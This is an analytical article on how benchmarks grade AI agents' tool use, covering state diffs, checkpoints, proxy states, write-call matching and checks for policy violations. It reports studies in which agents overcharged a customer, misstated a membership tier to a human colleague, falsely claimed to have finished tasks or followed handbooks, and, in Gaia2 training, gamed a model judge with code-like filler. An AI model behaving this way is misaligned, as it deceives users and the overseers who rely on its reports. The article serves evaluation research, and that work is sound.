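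In one task, the user has two copies of a text about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis. The agent has to delete the copy in the wrong folder, read the other and tag it "Latin_America" if it mentions Argentina. The grader saves all the tables before and after the run and computes the diff. One assertion checks that the misplaced copy was deleted, and another checks that a file was updated with the new tag. Each assertion specifies the kind of change, the table, the values of certain fields and the number of records that should match.

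The grader also checks that every change in the diff either matches an assertion or falls in a field that the reviewers have chosen to ignore, such as the time of the last update. If any change does neither, the task scores zero. For example, an agent that satisfies eight of ten assertions but deletes an unrelated file gets 0 out of 10.

Pysklo and colleagues report both the share of tasks passed and a score that gives credit for each satisfied assertion, as long as the run has no stray changes. The table shows results for six of their nine models, which received no documentation for the services.

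| Model | Assertion score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88.1 | 76% |
| Devstral 2512 | 86.0 | 74% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 74.9 | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.8 | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.3 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 38.0 | 29% |

Grok and Gemini have nearly the same assertion score, but Gemini finishes 15 percentage points more of the tasks. A developer who wants to know how often an agent can do a job without help should look at the second column.

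The results also depend on how familiar the models are with the software. Giving the models documentation for the relevant service raised the average pass rate by 7 points. For Box, much of the gain came from tasks that use "hubs", a feature from July 2025 that most of the models had never seen in training. Scores on those tasks rose by 19.0 points, compared with 3.4 for the other Box tasks. Without documentation, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to organise files through an older feature, got empty responses and reported that it had finished. It created the hub, added the files and checked the result when it had the documentation.

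A model judge looked for errors in 4,032 of the traces. Agents often recovered when a request failed during execution. When they had documentation, 54.8% of the runs with such an error still passed. No run passed if the agent had skipped part of the task. After a failed request, the stronger models were more likely to look up the correct value or check what an action required, while the weaker ones tended to repeat the same request.

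Pysklo and colleagues argue that τ-bench doesn't check whether an agent has changed unrelated records. This is true of the telecom assertions but not of the original grader, which requires the whole database to be identical to the goal state, so a run that cancelled an extra order would fail.

### Three rules for stray changes

The graders differ mainly in how they treat changes that the user didn't request. If the hotel in the quiet-room task also wants a note on the guest's record, the correct result has four changes: the request on the booking, the ticket's status, its resolution and the new note. The system gives every new note a random number.

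| Run | Final states identical | Required changes included | Required changes and nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the booking unchanged | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Makes the four changes, but the note has a different number | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Makes the four changes and cancels another guest's booking | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Makes the four changes, and cancels and then fully restores another booking | Pass | Pass | Pass |

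For the table, the last two rules match new records by content and ignore random numbers, and the note in the last run happens to have the expected number.

Only the middle rule lets the cancelled booking through. Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSkiller*, a system that generates training conversations for agents, use it to check their data. They require the changes in the reference run to be a subset of the changes the agent made:

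reference changes ⊆ agent's changes

They chose this rule so that agents could perform useful extra operations, but a subset test can't distinguish a helpful extra operation from a harmful one. Sun and colleagues combine it with a check on the calls and a model judge, and a conversation has to pass all three. The state check won't catch the cancelled booking, but either of the other two might.

Fei and colleagues require the agent's changes to match the target exactly, with no extra changes. If the agent and the reference run each create a new record in the same place, the grader compares the contents and ignores the randomly generated identifiers. It also ignores the order of items in lists.

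Without such exceptions, this rule would give the same verdicts as comparing whole databases, because two runs that start from the same state and make the same changes end in the same state. A diff is more practical because developers can choose which differences to ignore and see which record caused a failure.

A diff also makes partial credit possible, which is useful in reinforcement learning. Fei and colleagues calculate it as follows:

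score = M / (N + U)

The score is M / (N + U), where N is the number of required changes, M is the number the agent made correctly, and U is a penalty for unrequested changes that grows with the amount of data affected. In the paper's example, a task requires two changes, and the agent makes one of them and adds an unrelated record with two fields. Its score is 1 / (2 + 2), or 0.25. An agent scores 1 only if it makes every required change and no others.

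However, partial credit doesn't measure harm. In the quiet-room task, an agent that leaves the booking unchanged but makes the other three changes would score 3/4. An agent that makes all four but also cancels another guest's booking, which changes one field, would score 4/5. Most hotels would consider the second mistake worse. Fei and colleagues accept only exact matches when selecting example conversations for a model to imitate, so neither run would qualify. *Agent-Diff* avoids the problem by giving zero for any stray change, but a model in training would then learn less from a long run with one small mistake.

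The last row of the table is a problem for all three rules. A cancelled booking that the agent restores leaves no net change, even if the guest received an alarming email in the meantime. The office software in *Agent-Diff* doesn't model notifications. The developers treat them as irrelevant to the evaluation because the agent never sees them, but they probably matter to the people who receive them.

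Because of the same limitation, a check of the final state can miss steps that an agent skipped. One *StateForge* task asks the agent to remove Wi-Fi from an Amsterdam hotel's list of amenities and then restore it. If the agent skipped both steps, the list would be the same in the final state.

### When the right answer changes nothing

Many requests require no changes to the records. If a user asks a trading agent for the price of a share, the correct final state is the starting state, so an agent that does nothing passes a check of the records. The same is true when company policy requires the agent to refuse a request.

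A correct final state doesn't show that the agent looked up the information the user asked for, so τ-bench also checks messages, and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard checks the response as well as the state in its multi-turn tasks. An agent that is asked for a share price but never looks it up leaves the state correct but still fails. If the user then asks the agent to buy ten shares, the state check becomes more informative than the response check.

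Descriptions of the response check vary. LLM Stats' *BFCL-v3* calls it a check of "execution path correctness" and lists 1,000 test cases involving vehicles, trading, travel bookings and file systems. If the check depends on particular calls, it has some of the weaknesses of a reference sequence. Grading the claims in the final answer would avoid these weaknesses but requires a model judge or a text match.

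These tasks remain difficult for models that do well on τ²-bench. In tests by Fei and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro passed 38.3% of the leaderboard's multi-turn tasks, GPT-5.2 passed 21.1% and Claude Opus 4.5 passed 18.9%. Qwen3.5-4B averaged 84.4% across the three domains of τ²-bench but only 25.3% on these tasks. Some of the tasks leave out a function or a detail that the agent needs. The researchers used their own configuration of the benchmark, so their scores are more useful for comparing these models with one another than for comparison with results published elsewhere.

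### Inferring the state without a database

All of these graders need working software with records to inspect. A company may want to test an agent before the software exists, or may not have a year to build a copy of it. Chuang and colleagues at PayPal propose having a language model infer what the database would contain. They call the inferred contents a *proxy state*.

They begin by writing a scenario, which contains the user's goal, the facts that the user knows, the initial records, the expected final records and the way the agent should behave. A run then proceeds like this:

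1. One model plays the user and talks to the agent.
2. When the agent makes a tool call, another model plays the tool and writes a plausible result, based on the scenario and the current proxy state.
3. A third model, the state tracker, reads the whole history and updates the proxy state. It records a change only if the tool's result reported success.
4. At the end, a model judge compares the proxy state and the conversation with the scenario. It decides whether the agent reached the goal and, if not, whether the agent or the simulated user was at fault.

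Suppose a user wants to add $100 to an account. The scenario gives the current balance and a valid bank card. If the agent makes the right call and the simulated tool returns a success response, the tracker raises the balance by $100, and the judge finds the expected amount. As in a check against a real database, the agent can use any sequence of calls that produces that result.

Another judge checks whether the simulated user or tools invented information. In the standard setup, it found that the tools did so in 1.3% of runs and the user in 0.7%. These low rates depend on complete scenarios. When Chuang and colleagues deleted some of the facts from the scenarios, the models invented information to replace them, and they invented more as more facts were missing.

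The researchers state that the judges agree with people more than 90% of the time, but agreement was lower on the most important question, whether the agent had reached the goal. Two experts labelled 50 conversations. The reported agreement between both experts and the judge was 82.7% on that question and 94.7% for each of the two kinds of invention. The three figures average 90.7%, which may be the source of the claim of more than 90%.

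Even 82.7% may overstate how often the graders agreed. The figure matches an average over the three possible pairs of graders, with 124 agreements out of 150, but not a share of 50 conversations, since 41 would be 82% and 42 would be 84%. If it is such an average, both experts and the judge gave the same verdict on only 37 of the 50 conversations, or 74%. Some of the disagreement would be between the two experts, so the judge's error rate could be lower than these figures suggest.

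The state tracker is another source of error. Three people examined 50 of its updates and found 92% correct. Chuang and colleagues have the tracker reread the whole history after each call so that an early mistake doesn't necessarily carry over into later states. But the simulated tools also read the proxy state, so a mistake can affect what the agent sees next. When the researchers replaced the tracker with the weaker GPT-4o, the rate of invented tool results rose from 1.3% to 3.6%.

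The simulated user also causes some runs to fail. This happened in 3.6% of runs with a user who gave clear and complete instructions, 5.1% with a confused user, and 5.5% with an ambiguous one. The main results use the clear user so that most failures are the agent's own, but this choice also makes the test easier than much real customer service.

The choice of judge had the largest effect on scores. When Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced an OpenAI model as judge, GPT-5's success rate fell from 85.8% to 75.8%, and the other four agents lost between 5 and 12 points. The ranking of the five agents stayed the same, even when Gemini also simulated the user and the tools and tracked the state. A proxy state can therefore help a company choose between agents, but the success rate it produces is a poor guide to how many customers would get what they asked for.

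## Checking required and forbidden effects along the way

Checking the final state shows whether an agent succeeded, but usually not where it went wrong, and longer tasks have more steps that can fail. For example, if an agent asked to text a friend has sent no messages by the end of the run, it may never have found the friend's number, or it may have found the number and then run out of turns.

Test writers can learn more about a run by checking for *checkpoints*, which are effects or values that any correct run must produce along the way, such as turning on cellular service. The agent can reach them by different routes and do other things in between. A test can also include *forbidden effects*, which fail the run if they occur.

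Checkpoints can also catch skipped steps that a final-state check misses. In the StateForge task about the Amsterdam hotel's Wi-Fi, a test could have one checkpoint for the list without Wi-Fi and a later one for the restored list. An agent that does nothing would fail the first checkpoint.

### Milestones and minefields

The idea comes from *ToolSandbox*, a benchmark that Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024) built at Apple. They call checkpoints "milestones" and forbidden effects "minefields". The agent works on a simulated phone with 34 tools for things like contacts, messages, reminders and settings. Some tools depend on settings that the user never mentions. For example, the agent can't send a message while cellular service is off, and it can't turn the service on while the phone is in low battery mode.

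In one of the 1,032 scenarios, the user wants to send a text message and the cellular service is off. The test has four checkpoints:

1. The settings show that cellular service is on.
2. The agent has called `search_contacts` with the right arguments.
3. The agent has called `send_message` with the right arguments.
4. The message database contains a message to the right number with roughly the right text.

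The first two can happen in either order, but both must come before the third, and the third before the fourth. In Lu and colleagues' example run, the agent tries to send the message too early and gets a connection error. It then turns on the service and tries again, and the failed attempt does not lower its score.

To score a run, the grader uses snapshots of the phone's databases and the conversation at every turn. It measures how closely each snapshot matches each checkpoint, on a scale from 0 to 1. A phone number has to match exactly, while the text of a message can get partial credit for similar wording. If the number is wrong, the whole record gets 0, however good the text is. The grader then pairs checkpoints with snapshots in the way that gives the highest average, as long as the pairing respects the required order:

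score = average match with the checkpoints × (0 if a forbidden effect occurred, otherwise 1)

An agent that turns on the service and finds the contact but never tries to send the message scores (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 0.5, and the developer can see that the first two steps worked. In a real run, GPT-4o used most of its turns on the phone's settings and never finished the task, but the checkpoints showed that it had fixed the settings and requested the current location.

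Partial credit has the same weakness here as in a state diff. An agent that texts the wrong person after completing the first two steps could also score about 0.5. The test writer could prevent this by forbidding messages to any other number, but would have to think of it in advance. *Agent-Diff* fails a run for any unexpected change, so the test writer doesn't have to predict each kind of damage.

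Lu and colleagues mainly use forbidden effects for tasks that the agent can't complete. In one such task, the agent has a tool that calculates the difference between two times but no way to find the current time. GPT-4 made up the current time and called the tool, so it scored 0.

An agent can avoid every forbidden effect by doing very little. Mistral 7B, a small model, scored 76.8 out of 100 on the impossible tasks, compared with 42.0 for GPT-4o. Across all tasks, GPT-4o scored highest, at 73.0, while Mistral averaged 29.8. Lu and colleagues attribute Mistral's high score on the impossible tasks to its trouble recognising when to call a tool.

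These tests take a lot of work to write. Lu and colleagues had one expert write the scenarios and another try to solve them with the same information as the agent. They then put several models through at least four rounds of tests to find faulty checkpoints. To save effort, they started with simple scenarios and reused the checkpoints in harder or reworded versions. They acknowledge that writing checkpoints still requires deep knowledge of the tools and many iterations, which makes the method hard to scale, and they suggest automating the process.

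Several later projects simplify or automate parts of this work. *AgentAbstain* (2026) requires only that a run include every call in a set of critical actions. *MANTRA* (2026) generates checks that a certain call occurs, doesn't occur, or comes before or after another. In *DynSTEER*, a model proposes several sets of checkpoints for a task, and a program then determines which checkpoints are necessary.

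### Turning a successful run into a test

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMCPBench*, automate the whole process. They start from a run that worked and have a model extract the checkpoints from it:

1. A language model reads the descriptions of the tools on one or more MCP servers and writes realistic user goals.
2. An *explorer* agent pursues each goal on the live servers. Servers that can change data run in a sandbox, so the agent does no real damage.
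3. Another model, the *distiller*, turns a successful trace into a test. It writes a request that doesn't name the tools and lists the checkpoints, any forbidden effects, and any steps that must come in a certain order.
4. A program scores the original trace against the new test and rejects the test if a required effect is missing.

One kind of checkpoint requires a successful call to a tool from an equivalence set, often with particular arguments. The other requires certain values to appear in a tool result or in the agent's final message.

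In one task, the user wants to compare the financial health and recent performance of Apple, Microsoft and Google. The user asks for the latest ticker information, the most recent quarterly earnings and a year of price history. The distiller produced six checkpoints from the explorer's 11 calls.

| | What must appear in the run | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A call to `get_tickers_info` | Covers all three companies |
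| 2 | A call to `get_earnings` | Quarterly |
| 3 | A call to `download` or `get_price_history` | One year |
| 4 | A call to `get_financials` | Yearly balance sheet |
| 5 | A call to `get_financials` | Yearly income statement |
| 6 | A final message | Contains "Apple", "Microsoft", "Google", "fundamentals", "earnings" and "balance sheet" |

The six checkpoints can come in any order, and this task has no forbidden effects. The explorer got the prices with `download`, but the third checkpoint also accepts `get_price_history`.

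Some of the other checkpoints are stricter than the request. The request doesn't mention yearly statements, but an agent that judged the companies' health by their quarterly balance sheets would fail the fourth checkpoint. Others seem too lenient. As printed, the second checkpoint doesn't name a company, so an agent could apparently satisfy it by looking up only Apple's earnings.

Kamiński and colleagues state that they never grade the final answer, by which they mean that they don't compare it with a correct answer. The grader does search it for certain words at the sixth checkpoint, so an agent that wrote "Alphabet" instead of "Google" would fail.

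Kamiński and colleagues checked 100 of the tests by hand and considered 95 of them valid as written. Of the 264 tool checkpoints in the 100 tests, 261 matched a successful call in the original trace, and the team judged all 261 necessary. But they were checking their own work, and the review wasn't blind. The yearly statements in the example also suggest that they may sometimes have applied "necessary" too loosely.

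They also added the automatic check of the original trace only after generating some of the tests. When they applied it to the 750 tasks in their main study, the run that produced the test failed it in 104 cases.

### Why the agents don't use live servers

The explorer uses live servers, but the agents under test receive results recorded during the explorer's run, a method known as *replay*. The software returns a recorded result if the agent's call has a similarity of at least 0.75 to the recorded call, on a scale from 0 to 1, so small differences in the arguments don't prevent a match.

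Kamiński and colleagues rejected live scoring because the servers' answers change. They repeated 246 recorded traces on the live servers. Of the 938 calls that completed, 33% gave a result identical to the recorded one, 67% succeeded with a different result, and 0.4% failed because the tool or its data had changed. Another 320 calls failed for unknown reasons. If all of those failures were permanent, about 26% of calls would be broken.

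The amount of change varied widely by subject. Tools for software developers gave identical results 90% of the time, while science and health tools did so only 19% of the time. An agent tested live in July might therefore face a different task from one tested in June.

This is a strong argument against comparing answers with a fixed answer key, but a weaker one against checking effects on live servers, because many checkpoints don't depend on the exact result. In the example, an agent can satisfy the first five checkpoints whatever the price of Apple shares is that day. Live testing would make some tasks unreliable, but probably far fewer than 67%.

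### How much freedom replay leaves

Kamiński and colleagues call their checkpoints "path-agnostic", meaning that an agent can reach the required effects by any valid route. Replay limits this considerably, because a call with no counterpart in the recording returns an error even if it would have worked on the real server. Kamiński and colleagues acknowledge that a truly new route therefore fails.

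The agent can still reorder independent steps, make extra calls and use slightly different arguments, but its choice of tools is narrow. Only 15.5% of the 4,651 tool checkpoints in the full collection accept more than one tool. All 67 alternatives in the hand-checked sample were equivalent, but nobody has measured how many valid alternatives are missing from the lists.

Even a listed alternative may not work under replay, because it is available only if the explorer used it. In the finance task, the recorded calls include `download` but not `get_price_history`, so an agent that chose `get_price_history` would apparently get an error and fail the checkpoint. Kamiński and colleagues use this example to show that agents can take different paths. Choosing `get_price_history` would work on live servers, but it doesn't seem to work in the setting that produced their scores.

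Four models reviewed 4,500 failed tool checkpoints to estimate how many valid alternatives the grader misses. They found an equivalent effect in 4.9% to 5.7% of cases. The true rate could be higher because the models considered only successful calls, so they could not credit an agent that tried a valid new route if replay returned an error.

There are other ways to handle a call that isn't in the recording. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that a fixed list of responses doesn't cover new requests from an agent, so every replay system needs an explicit rule for them. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a test of travel planning, finds the eight most similar recorded calls and has a model write a plausible result based on them. The agent can then continue, but the result may be wrong. As with a proxy state, the test then depends partly on how well a model can imitate a tool.

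### What human reviewers thought of the verdicts

Human reviewers examined all 750 results from Qwen3.6-35B, the strongest model the researchers ran on their own hardware. Some results received more than one review, for a total of 975 reviews.

| | Reviewer passed the run | Reviewer failed the run |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passed the run | 488 | 26 |
| Grader failed the run | 230 | 231 |

The reviewers agreed with the grader in 74% of cases. They confirmed about 95% of its passes but only half of its fails, so most of its errors were false fails, and its passes are much more reliable than its fails.

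The grader passed 53% of the reviewed runs and the reviewers passed 74%, so Kamiński and colleagues treat their scores as lower bounds on what the models can do. They also report a chance-corrected agreement of 0.76 as evidence that the scoring is reliable, but that figure measures the reviewers' agreement with one another about the grader, not their agreement with the grader.

The missing tool alternatives may explain only some of the false fails. Across all the models, 49% of the unmet checkpoints required a value or piece of evidence, often one the agent had to assemble from several results. Kamiński and colleagues say that some of these failures reflect the grader's strictness. In the example, a good comparison of the three companies could fail because it never uses the word "fundamentals".

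Because the reviewers looked at only one model, it isn't clear whether the grader treats all models equally. A model that tends to work the way the explorer does could score higher than an equally capable one that completes tasks differently.

A grader that checks effects can miss mistakes in how an agent uses its results. Such mistakes were common in *MCP-Atlas*, but reviewers rejected only 5% of the grader's passes in this study, so the problem seems small for these tasks, at least for this model.

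### Results for 24 models

The study covers 121 servers and 750 tasks, with 50 in each of 15 categories. Each agent gets the tools it needs for the task and eight distractors. Kamiński and colleagues report pass^3, which credits a model for a task only if it passes all three attempts.

The scores range from 7% to 51%. Here are the results for the eight models that the researchers accessed through their developers' or other companies' services, and for the best and worst of the 16 that they ran themselves.

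| Model | Tasks passed three times out of three |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 51.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 50.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B (run locally) | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.4% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 42.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 31.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 25.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B (run locally) | 7.2% |

The full set of 24 models includes small ones from Anthropic and OpenAI and several of Google's open Gemma models, but none of the three companies' best. Much stronger agents exist, so the study doesn't show how well the best agents can do these tasks.

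GLM-5.1's second place is also doubtful. It passed 71.9% of the tasks that models from its own family helped create but only 46.4% of the others. When each model is scored without the tasks its own family helped create, GLM-5.1 drops to third and the rest of the ranking barely changes.

Every model failed on the same 31% of the tasks. Some of those tasks are probably faulty. The 104 tasks whose original run fails the test were 4.3 times as likely as the others to go unsolved. If that ratio is right, they account for about 40% of the roughly 230 unsolved tasks. Removing all 104 leaves the ranking unchanged, and Kamiński and colleagues report that it raises every model's score by about six points. This can't be true of the weakest models. SmolLM3 solved 54 tasks, so its score could rise from 7.2% to at most 8.4%.

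Averaged over all 24 models, the pass rate fell from 39% for tasks that needed one or two tools in a chain to 23% for three or four and 13% for five or more. Longer tasks give agents more chances to make a mistake, but they also give the grader more chances to reject a valid step. The agents' own decline may therefore be less steep than these figures suggest, but the human review doesn't break down the false fails by task length.

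The agents rarely did anything forbidden. They used a destructive tool in 75 of the 8,496 runs where one was forbidden (0.9%), and the rate was low even for the weakest models.

Having to find the right tools made the tasks harder. In an experiment on 150 tasks, four of the models had to work with the eight tools that a search system picked from a catalogue of 1,168. Their single-attempt pass rates fell by 16 to 23 points. When the search system left out a tool the task required, the agent almost always failed. In the main results, every agent starts with the tools it needs, so those scores don't measure its ability to find them.

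### Checking every write call

Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, take a stricter approach. Their agents work on a simulated phone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service. For each of 800 scenarios, people wrote down the smallest set of write calls that completes the task. The grader ignores read calls and compares the agent's write calls with that set:

1. It counts how often the agent used each write tool. The counts must match the solution exactly.
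2. It looks for an agent call that corresponds to each call in the solution. Details such as the identifier of an email must be identical, while a model judge decides whether differently worded messages are equivalent.
3. It checks that each call comes after the calls it depends on. Independent calls can come in any order.
4. If the task specifies a time, it checks that the agent acted between 5 seconds before and 25 seconds after that time.

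The run passes only if every call in the solution has a match. In a scenario with several rounds of conversation, the grader checks each round and normally starts the next only if the agent has passed so far.

In one scenario, the user wants the agent to message several colleagues to ask who is ordering a cab, and to order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. The agent can message the colleagues in any order, but it has to order the cab at about the right time. If it ordered the cab after one minute, the database could end up with the same booking, so a check of the final state might miss the error that the timing rule catches.

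The grader also catches changes that an agent later reverses. *ARE* (2025), Meta's earlier paper on the software behind the benchmark, describes an agent that adds a calendar event in the wrong place and then corrects it. The final calendar is right, but the run fails because the agent made extra write calls. The same check would catch an agent that cancelled another guest's hotel booking and then restored it.

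Whether a corrected mistake should fail a run depends on the task. Creating the wrong calendar event has consequences if it sends an invitation to 20 people, but most users wouldn't care about a private reminder that the agent fixed a second later. The grader treats both cases the same way.

The rule also assumes that only one set of write calls is correct. If the solution uses the Chats app to contact someone and the agent uses Messages, the run fails. Scenario writers therefore have to state the user's preferences clearly. *Gaia2* gives agents complete freedom to look things up and some freedom in the order of their changes, but almost none in which changes they make.

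To test the grader, Froger and colleagues labelled 450 runs by hand and compared its verdicts with those of a model judge that received the agent's actions and all the criteria. Precision is the share of a grader's passes that were correct, and recall is the share of correct runs that it passed.

| Grader | Agreement with labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge alone | 72% | 53% | 83% |
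| Write-call grader | 98% | 99% | 95% |

When the judge worked alone, nearly half of the runs it passed should have failed. Both graders used the same model, so dividing the work into small checks and having the model judge only the wording made a large difference. The write-call grader still agreed with the labels 96% of the time when two other models replaced the original judge.

These figures look much better than the 74% agreement for *DynamicMCPBench*, but they measure only how accurately the grader applies its rules, not whether the rules are right. The labels for *Gaia2* record the verdict that the grader was supposed to reach under those rules. If an agent sent a good message through the wrong app, the correct label would be a fail.

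When Froger and colleagues used the grader to train an agent, the agent also learned to exploit the remaining model judge. Some tasks require only one write call, a message answering the user's question. The agent learned to fill this message with long strings that looked like code. They contained no useful answer but confused the judge into passing them. In later experiments, a general check on the style of the agent's messages stopped this.

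Even without such tricks, the timing rule greatly affected the scores of models from 2025. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had the best overall result, 42.1%, but passed none of the time-sensitive scenarios. The simulated clock kept running while the model was thinking, so it often acted too late. When Froger and colleagues stopped counting thinking time, its score on those scenarios rose to 34.4%.

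## Finding broken rules behind correct outcomes

An agent can produce every required effect and still treat the customer badly. In one of τ-bench's airline tasks, a passenger named Omar Rossi wants to upgrade a basic economy ticket to economy. An agent running on Mistral-Large-3 told him the upgrade would cost $69, and he agreed. The agent then charged $209 to his gift card. The task required the upgrade and payment by gift card, so the final database was correct and the run got full marks.

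*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls this a *corrupt success*, a run whose outcome is scored correct although the agent broke a rule or misinformed the user. A reference sequence wouldn't have caught the fault, because the agent made the right calls with the right arguments, but what it told Omar didn't match what it did.

Graders can look for broken rules without prescribing a sequence of actions, because a rule such as "never charge more than the customer agreed to" applies whatever steps the agent takes.

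### Four comparisons within a trace

Cao and colleagues' method, *Procedure-Aware Evaluation*, sorts an agent's actions into reads, writes and messages to the user. It compares these actions with one another, with the data the tools returned, and with the company policy the agent must follow. The examples in this table all come from runs on airline tasks in which the agent got full marks.

| Test | What it compares | Example of a violation |
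|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | Actions with the policy | Charges $209 without the customer's consent to that amount |
| Policy faithfulness | Statements about the policy with its text | Describes a "48-hour free cancellation window" that doesn't exist |
| Execution consistency | Claimed or promised actions with actual calls | Agrees to transfer the customer to a human agent but never makes the call |
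| Data faithfulness | Reported facts with retrieved data | Gives a departure time of 5 p.m. when the tool returned 23:00 |

Two further tests cover whether the agent respected the user's stated wishes and whether it answered direct questions. Each of the six tests gives a 1 or a 0, and so does the benchmark's own check. The *gated* score is the product of all seven, so a run counts as a clean success only if it passes everything.

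Some of these violations mislead people outside the conversation. In another task, a customer falsely claims to be a Gold member and demands compensation for a delayed flight. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her membership as "regular", but then transferred her to a human agent with a summary describing her as a Gold member. The database was unchanged, as the task required. An employee who trusted the summary might have given her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

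### How many successes were corrupt

Cao and colleagues tested three models on τ-bench's shop and airline tasks, with four attempts at each task. GPT-5 served as the model judge for the six tests and received the policy, the answer key and the full trace.

| Model and domain | Success rate | Gated success rate | Share of successes that were corrupt | Pass^4 | Gated pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
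| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

In the shop, Mistral has a higher success rate than Kimi but a lower gated score. A company that chose by success rate would get the agent that misinforms its customers more often.

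Gated pass^4 is so low because a single slip in any of the four runs fails the task. GPT-5 had at least one clean success on 87% of the shop tasks, so it could do most of them properly, but not consistently. All three models date from 2025, so the figures may not apply to current agents.

The results also depend on GPT-5's judgement. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that GPT-5 had flagged as corrupt and confirmed 30 of 32 for GPT-5 itself, 34 of 36 for Kimi and 60 of 63 for Mistral. Removing the seven false alarms would lower the corrupt shares only slightly, to about 25%, 35% and 75%.

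GPT-5 also judged its own runs, and it ranked best. It doesn't seem to have judged the other models unfairly, since its false alarms were about equally rare for all three models. But it may have missed some of its own violations. The review of the 131 runs can't rule this out, because it didn't include runs in which GPT-5 had found no violations. The team also didn't review all the flagged shop runs, where gating had its largest effect.

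Confirming a violation that a judge has already pointed out is also easier than finding one. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports much worse results for judgements of policy compliance on τ²-bench. Human annotators agreed with each other only 65% to 74% of the time. Labelling every run "compliant" gave a weighted agreement of 0.688 with the human labels, and no automatic evaluator scored above 0.672. The annotators disagreed partly because they had to interpret the policy and imagine what the agent should have done instead. The paper proposes turning each clause of the policy into a separate test on events in the trace.

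### Faults in the benchmark

Cao and colleagues also read traces of runs in which they found the benchmark at fault. In one task, a customer, Sophia Taylor, has a family emergency and wants to cancel a basic economy ticket. The policy doesn't allow the agent to cancel it, change the date or add insurance. GPT-5 refused all three requests and offered her a new booking for $186, which she accepted.

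GPT-5 never made the booking because the simulated user put its end-of-conversation marker in the same message as its confirmation. The run got full marks because the database was unchanged. If the conversation had lasted one more turn, GPT-5 would have made the booking and failed the task.

Three faults combined here:

- The task's author hadn't considered a new booking, although the policy allows agents to make one.
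- The task's written conditions forbid only cancelling or changing the old booking, but the database comparison rejects any change at all.
- The simulated user ended the conversation before the agent could act.

The run still counts as corrupt for another reason, since GPT-5 had tried to transfer Sophia to a human agent after she explicitly refused.

Cao and colleagues blame the simulated user for the missing booking in this run. Two Mistral runs ended the same way, with the customer's confirmation and the end marker in one message. In those runs, however, they suspect Mistral of a systematic failure to carry out promised actions, which they call "phantom execution". Mistral had no turn left in which to act, so the execution-consistency results probably exaggerate how often agents break their promises. Both runs are still corrupt successes because they contain other serious violations, such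 as giving the price of a business-class upgrade for one passenger as the price for three.

### Checks that the agent skipped

An agent can also reach the right outcome by luck. Suppose an airline allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking, and a customer asks to cancel a reservation they say they made this morning. If the agent cancels without checking the booking date, and the customer is telling the truth, the final database is correct. But a customer who lied about the date could get a refund in the same way.

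Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, developed a way to detect these skipped checks at IBM Research:

1. A language model translates the policy into *guard code*, small programs that check whether a write call is allowed. The guard for cancellations, for example, fetches the reservation and calculates its age.
2. For each write call in a trace, the grader runs the guard code with the same arguments.
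3. When the guard code needs to look something up, the grader searches the earlier part of the trace for the same lookup, or for another that provides the same information.
4. If it finds none, it records a *near miss*.

The third step uses equivalence sets to test a rule rather than to match a reference. The agent could learn the booking date from the reservation's details or from a tool that returns only the timestamp, at any point before the cancellation.

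Rabinovich and colleagues tested six models on a corrected version of τ²-bench's airline tasks. Among the runs that included write calls and ended in the correct state, 8% to 17% had a near miss. The method's accuracy depends on the code that searches the trace. Results from code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched one researcher's labels perfectly, but code written by GPT-5.1-Codex often failed to recognise lookups that the agent had made, which produced many false alarms.

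Counting calls instead of runs gives higher rates. *PolicyGuide* (2026), which presents a method for guiding agents through a policy, reports that 25.4% of a plain agent's write calls in passing airline runs lacked a required lookup, compared with 47.6% in passing shop runs.

A lookup doesn't prove that the agent used the result. In *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), which tests whether agents follow long company handbooks, agents frequently performed a required check and then acted against its result. The near-miss test would pass those write calls because the information was in the trace. A company also can't rely on the agent's own account. In nearly every failed run in that benchmark, the agent ended by confidently stating that it had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had violated.

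### Rules taken from the agent's instructions

Guard code covers the conditions for write calls, but an agent's instructions usually contain many other rules, such as how to talk to customers and when to use a calculator. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to list the explicit requirements in the agent's instructions and tool descriptions. For τ²-bench's airline domain, it found 68 rules about the agent's messages and 36 about the order or combination of its actions. Model judges then check each trace against the rules.

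Sharma and colleagues applied AgentPex to 424 traces from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which are all old models now. Of the 58 Claude runs with a perfect benchmark score, 48 (83%) broke at least one rule.

The most common violation was fairly trivial, so this number is less alarming than it sounds. The instructions tell the agent not to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message. Claude did both in 449 of the 723 recorded violations, for example by telling a customer that it would proceed with a cancellation while making the call. The customer still gets the right result. This is often harmless, but it could do harm if the message announces success before the tool has responded, or if the company's software can't handle both at once.

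This violation may also account for almost all of the 83%. Sharma and colleagues appear to say that it occurred in 128 of Claude's 140 traces. If so, only 12 traces were free of it, so at least 46 of the 58 perfect runs included it. The share of perfect runs with a more serious violation could be much smaller.

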